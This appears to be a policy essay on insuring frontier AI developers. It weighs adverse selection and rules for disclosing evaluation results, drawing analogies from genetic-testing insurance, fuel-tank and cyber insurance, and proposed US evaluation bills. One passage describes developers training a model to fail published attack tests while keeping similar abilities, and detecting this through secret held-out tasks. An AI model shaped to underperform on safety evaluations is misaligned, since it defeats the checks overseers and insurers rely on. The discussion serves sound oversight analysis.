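Owners of underground fuel tanks responded in this way when their insurance changed. Some American states ran programmes that helped pay to clean up leaks, which can pollute water supplies. Private insurers commonly charge according to risk, but government programmes rarely do. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used 14 years of data on individual sites to study what happened when a state ended its programme and owners had to use private insurance.

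The change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state over eight years and avoided over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm. They attribute the drop to private insurers, which gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before an accident.

This is much better evidence on how companies respond to prices than anything in the genetic studies. But it concerns moral hazard, not adverse selection, and fuel tanks are far easier to insure than AI models. If the 3,000 leaks avoided were about a fifth of the total, the state would otherwise have had roughly 15,000 in eight years. Insurers could learn from thousands of claims which tanks were likely to leak, whereas an AI insurer would have to set its prices before seeing any catastrophes.

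Cyber insurance, which covers a risk closer to AI, has a less encouraging record. The Geneva Association finds that policy terms do not always give companies with weak security strong incentives to improve it. In a survey it cites, 32.5% of respondents didn't know about any free risk management services included in their policy.

Trout expects insurance to do more good where a catastrophe would hurt outsiders than where a product only fails its buyers, because customers already punish companies that sell bad products. The blackout hurt people who were not the developer's customers and could not have protected themselves by choosing a different model. That could make insurers' influence more valuable, but it doesn't make their prices more accurate.

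Developers choose their risks, which also weakens the moral case for keeping results from insurers. Countries restrict the use of genetic results partly because it seems unfair to charge people more for genes they inherited. But a developer decides to build a dangerous model and expects to profit from it, so a higher premium is closer to a surcharge for reckless driving. Developers can't control everything that affects their premiums, such as how skilled criminals become, but neither can most businesses.

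The other reason for restricting insurers' use of genetic test results is that people should not be afraid to take useful tests, and this applies to developers whether or not they chose the risk. A company that tests thoroughly may look more dangerous than a rival that barely tests. If insurers charge the thorough company more, they discourage the testing they most need it to do.

### No disasters to check the tests against

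Researchers can check a genetic test by seeing who later falls ill. Azevedo and colleagues had data on 181,902 men for their prostate cancer analysis and could relate polygenic scores to diagnoses. An insurer allowed to use the scores could therefore estimate roughly how many claims to expect from men with a given score.

Nobody can do this for catastrophic AI harm. Even 20 years without a catastrophe would reveal little about the true risk.

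A developer with a bad evaluation result knows less about its risk than someone with a positive Huntington test. It knows that its model can do something alarming, but its engineers may disagree about how likely this is to cause a disaster. That should make adverse selection weaker than in the earlier examples, which assumed that tests reveal a company's true risk. Managers are less likely to cancel a policy, or buy a bigger one, because of a result they don't know how to interpret.

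The same uncertainty makes disclosure less valuable, because an insurer that receives the result would also struggle to use it to set a premium. The insurer might still learn enough to insist on better safeguards, since it only needs to recognise a danger to do that, even if it can't calculate the exact chance of a loss.

Even a risk with many recorded incidents can be hard to score. SecurityScorecard, a company that rates cybersecurity, grades businesses from A to F on factors such as how quickly they install security fixes. Oyima-Antseleve cites an analysis in which businesses graded F were 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those graded A. In Oyima-Antseleve's own analysis, the score did not help predict breaches after adjustment for insurance, company size and other factors, though the sample was small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected. An AI insurer that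 relied on evaluation scores would not have a similar record of incidents to check them against.

### Which findings survive?

The best argument for using the genetic evidence is that adverse selection works the same way whatever the test measures. It requires buyers to know something about their risk that the price doesn't reflect, and to act on it. Genetics is one of the few fields in which researchers can observe both what buyers know and what they buy. The genetic evidence also suggests that a model of AI developers should allow for some developers ignoring their results, as about half of the known Huntington carriers did.

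The best argument against applying the genetic findings to AI developers is that genetic studies mostly concern who pays for an illness, while the main concern with AI is whether the catastrophe happens at all. In the five-developer example, if a rule kept test results from insurers and the dangerous developer paid the same price as everyone else, its premium would give it no reason to improve its safeguards. The rule could still look successful if all five companies stayed insured. The victims of a blackout would bear much of the cost, but a model that counts only insurers and their customers leaves them out.

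The second argument is stronger for choosing AI rules, because those rules should be judged partly by how much harm they prevent, while the first is stronger on the narrower question of whether hidden results could damage the insurance market. The table shows how far each genetic finding applies.

| Genetic finding | Condition that produced it | Do developers meet the condition? | Does the finding carry over? |
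|---|---|---|---|
| People at high risk buy more cover | They trust the result and benefit from the policy themselves | Partly, if they have enough assets to protect | Probably, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| The market survives while few buyers know their risk | There are many buyers, and few have taken a test | No | No |
| Fear of disclosure deters some tests | People are free to refuse the test | Only for tests that the law does not require | Partly, and it may affect how thoroughly developers test |

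British insurers have managed for more than 20 years with almost no access to predictive genetic results. This is the most reassuring genetic finding, but it does not show that AI insurers could manage without evaluation results. British insurers spread their risk over many customers, few of whom know anything alarming about their genes. An insurer of frontier AI developers might have only five customers, and all of them would probably have evaluation results.

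## Which disclosure rules would keep the market working?

Whether the insurance market keeps working depends partly on who can see and use developers' evaluation results. The table applies six possible rules to the earlier example, in which four safe developers each have an expected loss of $5 million a year and a dangerous one has $20 million. As before, a developer will pay at most 1.4 times its expected loss for insurance, the insurer charges only what it expects to pay out, and a test reveals the true risk.

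| Rule | Each safe developer pays | The dangerous developer pays | Do safe developers stay insured? | Do developers still test? | Does the price reward care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private results, voluntary cover | Nothing (uninsured) | $20 million | No | Yes, privately | Only for safeguards the insurer can see |
| Voluntary disclosure | $5 million | $20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory testing, with results going to insurers | $5 million | $20 million | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only the required tests | Yes |
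| Bar on insurers' use of results | Nothing (uninsured) | $20 million | No | Yes, privately | Only for safeguards the insurer can see |
| Compulsory cover at a common price | $8 million | $8 million | Yes, by law | They have little financial reason to | No |
| Cover bought before the test at a fixed price | $8 million | $8 million | Yes, if the contract holds them | Yes, if the contract requires it | Only if the contract adds a reward |

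The current market is closest to voluntary disclosure, because underwriters can ask for results and developers can refuse to show them.

### Hiding results or showing them

Premiums are the same whether results are kept private or their use is barred, because the insurer can't tell the developers apart in either case. But a bar also stops a safe developer from proving that it is safe. The best policy an insurer could then offer the safe developer is a small one that the dangerous developer wouldn't want, such as the earlier policy with $300 million of cover for $1.5 million.

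Barigozzi and Henriet (2008), in *Genetic Information*, find the same result for health insurance. They compare four rules for genetic tests that help people catch a disease early and reduce its harm. A rough equivalent for AI is a system that cuts off an attacker's access to a model before the damage spreads. In their model, the best rule is a duty to disclose the results of any test a person has chosen to take, and the worst is a ban on insurers using test results, because it leaves low-risk people with only partial cover. Peter, Richter and Thistle ranked these two rules the same way for measures that make a loss less likely.

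The duty to disclose ranks well in Barigozzi and Henriet's model partly because people can avoid it by not getting tested, which they do when the risk of a higher premium outweighs the benefit of early treatment. Their ignorance harms nobody else, whereas an untested AI model could harm many other people. The ranking therefore supports showing results to insurers, but it is a poor argument for letting developers choose whether to test.

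Voluntary disclosure can lead developers to test even when the law doesn't require it. Suppose the insurer charges $20 million to any developer that doesn't show a good result. A developer that hasn't tested would rather go uninsured, at a cost equivalent to $11.2 million, but testing would cost it only $8 million on average. Rees (2004) argues similarly in *Medical Testing and Insurance Markets* that fear of higher premiums need not deter genetic testing, as long as people can volunteer their results and insurers can't see who has been tested.

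This pressure can also lead to wasteful tests. *Self‐Insurance With Genetic Testing Tools* describes a 2002 model by Hoel and Iversen in which people who rely mainly on voluntary insurance may take tests that aren't worthwhile for society. This is less of a concern with AI developers, because their tests can help prevent a disaster. A bigger concern is that a developer could disclose only its best results. Compulsory testing by an outsider would prevent this without changing the premiums in the table.

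*Genetic Testing and Genetic Discrimination* also finds that voluntary disclosure and compulsory testing are equivalent in its model. But it warns that an accurate price can be too high for some high-risk buyers, and keeping everyone insured then requires a subsidy from the others. The dangerous developer in the example would pay up to $28 million, so it stays insured, but a judgment-proof developer might go uninsured.

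### What a mandate changes

Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, because safe developers could no longer leave. Trout wrote in 2024 that mandating insurance "eliminates adverse selection". But a mandate wouldn't help insurers identify dangerous developers, so it wouldn't make prices more accurate.

A common price can even penalise a developer for becoming safer. If the dangerous developer installed the $3 million safeguards from the earlier example, its expected loss would halve to $10 million. Total expected losses would fall from $40 million to $30 million, and the common price from $8 million to $6 million. The developer would spend $3 million to save $2 million on insurance, while the four safe developers would save $8 million between them without doing anything.

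A common price is also hard to maintain. Rees points out that if a regulator fixes only the price, low-risk buyers will choose less cover and high-risk buyers more, so the regulator has to fix the amount of cover as well. Competition between insurers could also break the common price. If one insurer identified two of the safe developers and offered them policies at $6 million each, the insurer left with the other three would have to charge $10 million each. The law would not prevent this, because it would require every developer to be insured but not with the same insurer. A single mutual or pool, which Trout prefers, would avoid the problem.

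Trout's 2025 article doesn't propose a common price. He argues that compulsory insurance encourages care to the extent that the insurer can see it and adjust the premium, so his mandate works best with disclosure. If the law required both insurance and disclosure, the safe developers would pay $5 million each and the dangerous one $20 million, and none could leave. The dangerous developer could then cut its total cost to $13 million by installing the safeguards.

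Trout cites a 2019 study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower as evidence that mandates can improve outcomes. He also mentions the alternative of requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Economic theory suggests that an asset requirement may work better when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and that insurance may work better when it mainly controls the size of the accident. An asset requirement avoids adverse selection because the developer that knows the test result also bears the loss, but it doesn't bring in an outside inspector.

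Rees describes a way to share costs equally while still rewarding care. The insurer charges accurate prices, and the government taxes low-risk policies to fund a fixed subsidy for high-risk ones. In the example, each safe developer would pay a $3 million tax and the dangerous one would receive $12 million, so each of the five would pay $8 million overall. If the dangerous developer halved its risk, its premium would fall by $10 million and it would keep the subsidy. But the subsidy is harder to justify for a company that chose its risk than for people who inherited theirs.

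### Tabarrok's insurance against a bad result

The last rule in the table comes from the economist Alexander Tabarrok, who argued in *Genetic Testing* (1994) that laws letting people withhold genetic results would cause adverse selection. He instead proposed "genetic insurance", which people would buy before taking a test. It would give anyone with a bad result enough money to cover their higher health insurance premiums, while those with good results would lose the fee but pay lower premiums.

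In the AI example, each developer has a 20% chance of a bad result, which would raise its premium from $5 million to $20 million. Before testing, it could pay $3 million for a policy that pays out $15 million if the result is bad. A safe developer would then pay $3 million plus a $5 million premium. A dangerous developer would pay $3 million plus a $20 million premium, and receive $15 million. Both would pay a net $8 million, and the liability insurer could see every result.

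In *Time for Genetic Insurance*, Tabarrok (2003) describes this as a free-market idea that also draws partly on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Before a genetic test, people don't know which genes they have, so they can agree to share the cost of bad luck.

The obvious way to cheat genetic insurance is to take the genetic test in secret before buying the policy. Tabarrok would ban testing anyone who had not bought the insurance. In *Notes on Genetic Insurance* (2003), he adds that the contract could forbid earlier tests, and compares cheating this way to buying home insurance after a burglary.

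Rees makes the more serious objection that people know their family history before they take any test, so those with affected relatives would be the most eager to buy insurance. If insurers also know the history, they will charge those people more, and the insurance will no longer spread the cost across the whole population.

An AI developer can estimate how its next model will test from how its earlier models did, much as a person can estimate genetic risk from family history. Suppose one developer's last model nearly broke into a simulated power grid, and its engineers put the chance of a bad result for the next model at 50%. The policy that pays $15 million after a bad result is worth $7.5 million on average to this developer, but only $750,000 to one that puts the chance at 5%. At a price of $3 million, the first would buy it and the second might refuse, so adverse selection would occur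 before the test instead of after it.

Barigozzi and Henriet show that compulsory genetic insurance would achieve the best outcome in their model, where nobody knows their own risk in advance. They note that real health insurers don't sell cover against a rise in premiums after a test, and leave the reasons to future research.

### A policy signed before training

A developer could get similar protection from a single policy that it signs before training a model. The policy might run for three years at $8 million a year, whatever the evaluations find.

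Both sides would have to stay in the contract. A developer whose model turned out to be safe could buy cover elsewhere for $5 million. If every such developer did so, the insurer would keep only the one with the dangerous model and lose $12 million a year. The contract could prevent this by charging a developer that leaves $3 million for each remaining year. The insurer would have to give up its right to cancel the policy or raise the price after a bad evaluation result.

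*Genetic Insurance* (Tabarrok 2024) explains that the economist John Cochrane later extended Tabarrok's idea to any new information about a person's health. In Cochrane's version, the insurer pays a lump sum to a customer whose premium rises, so that the customer can afford to switch insurers. With three years left, the dangerous developer would receive $36 million (ignoring interest), enough to cover the difference between annual premiums of $8 million and $20 million.

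The policy would also have to describe the planned model, including its intended abilities, the size of its training run and who would have access to it. Otherwise a developer could buy a policy for a modest chatbot and then train a model to attack computer networks. The fixed price should still apply if a test result is surprising, but not if the developer changes its plans. It may be hard to tell the two apart, because engineers often half expect the abilities that a test later finds.

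With a fixed price, spending $3 million on safeguards would not lower the dangerous developer's premium, but it would save the insurer $10 million in expected claims. The contract should therefore require the developer to test the model and install the safeguards, and the insurer should pay for the safeguards. The insurer's total costs for all five developers would then be $33 million, so it could charge each one $6.6 million instead of $8 million.

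A developer would probably release several more models before the policy ended. Each model would need its own policy or a pricing formula agreed in advance. An insurer might charge extra for promising not to raise its price when so much could change. Untested developers would accept some increase, since each would pay up to $11.2 million.

### An independent evaluator

Disclosure is much more useful if somebody other than the developer runs the same tests on every model. Trout and colleagues explain that insurers have paid for such work before, funding Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products and, in 1959, founding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which developed crash ratings for cars. They say their company, AIUC, is developing similar standards, audits and risk models for AI. But AIUC also sells insurance, so a neutral evaluator would be more credible.

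Several proposals in Congress would bring in outside evaluators. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

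Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls Anthropic's bill an early, private draft and says it would override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. Benedetto and Lewis' *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would also require independent evaluation.

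Senators have also discussed sending government auditors to test models, although President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). These proposals would give evaluation results to the government, and Anthropic's draft would also require public reports. Insurers could use anything made public, but they would need a separate right to see the rest.

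Developers could still train their models for the test even if an independent evaluator ran it. In the example, a good result saves a developer $15 million a year, which gives it a reason to train the model to fail the attack tasks it knows about, even if the model can still do similar ones. The evaluator could keep some tasks secret and compare the scores. If a model succeeded at 2% of the published tasks but 40% of similar secret ones, that would strongly suggest it had been trained to fail the published ones. However, outsiders can't check the quality of secret tasks, and the tasks may leak after repeated use.

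Anthropic's rule on payment would not make evaluators fully independent either. If developers could choose their evaluator, a lenient one would attract more business. The insurer or a public body could instead choose the evaluator and charge the developer.

### Confidential access for insurers

Developers will worry that insurers might leak the evaluation results they see. A full report could reveal trade secrets to rivals (who would part-own the insurer if it were a mutual) or show criminals how to attack a power grid.

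The evaluator could keep the full report and give the insurer only a grade. In the example, a grade would be enough to separate a $5 million risk from a $20 million one. A real underwriter would also need to know about access and safeguards. The insurer's experts could read the full report at the evaluator's office without taking copies. This would make a leak less likely, but the insurer would find it harder to get a second opinion.

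A developer's premium could reveal its evaluation results. If journalists learned that one developer paid four times as much as its rivals, they could guess why. Insurers would have to keep premiums confidential too, which would deprive the public of a useful warning.

### Keeping results out of court

Developers would probably be more candid with insurers if the victims of a disaster couldn't use evaluation results in court. The cybersecurity interviews suggest that this protection would improve what companies write down more than it would increase the number of tests they run. But it could also hide negligence from the people a developer had harmed.

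In an earlier example, the chance that a court would hold a developer liable for a blackout rose from 50% to 80% if the developer knew about a bad test result. With damages of $5 billion, keeping the result out of court would reduce the victims' average award from $4 billion to $2.5 billion. The court would treat a developer that ignored a clear warning like one that never received it.

A narrower rule could protect only the report written for the insurer. Victims could still obtain the original test logs and question the engineers. This would be fairer to victims but would give developers less reason to be candid, because the logs might be as damaging as the report.

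Strict liability would make the choice easier, because victims would need the developer's records only to show that its model caused the blackout.

Trout prefers more transparency to more secrecy. He argues that laws requiring companies to report data breaches made it harder for them to hide evidence, so companies and their insurers put more effort into preventing harm. He doesn't measure that effect, but the example is a reason to keep any protection narrow.

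### Reporting new findings

An insurance policy could require a developer to report new findings before the policy comes up for renewal. Anthropic's draft bill would make evaluators report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the policy could set a similar deadline for telling the insurer.

The insurance contract would have to specify which evaluation results the developer must disclose. A vague duty would lead cautious developers to send the insurer every failed test, and others to send almost nothing. A clearer rule would list the events that must be reported, such as a model's first success in taking control of a simulated power grid, or the discovery that criminals had got past a safeguard.

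If the insurer could raise the premium immediately after a bad finding, the developer could pay up to $12 million a year more than the common price, so it might avoid tests the policy didn't require. The contract could instead fix the price until renewal but let the insurer insist on new safeguards. The developer would then have less reason to avoid testing, but it would still have some, because it would expect a bad finding to raise the price at renewal.

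The rules also have to penalize developers for hiding findings. If the insurer could refuse to pay after a blackout, the victims would suffer for the developer's dishonesty. The policy could instead require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer. That would work against a company with Anthropic's assets, but if the developer were bankrupt, the insurer would bear the loss. The insurer would therefore have a strong reason to check for unreported results before a disaster.
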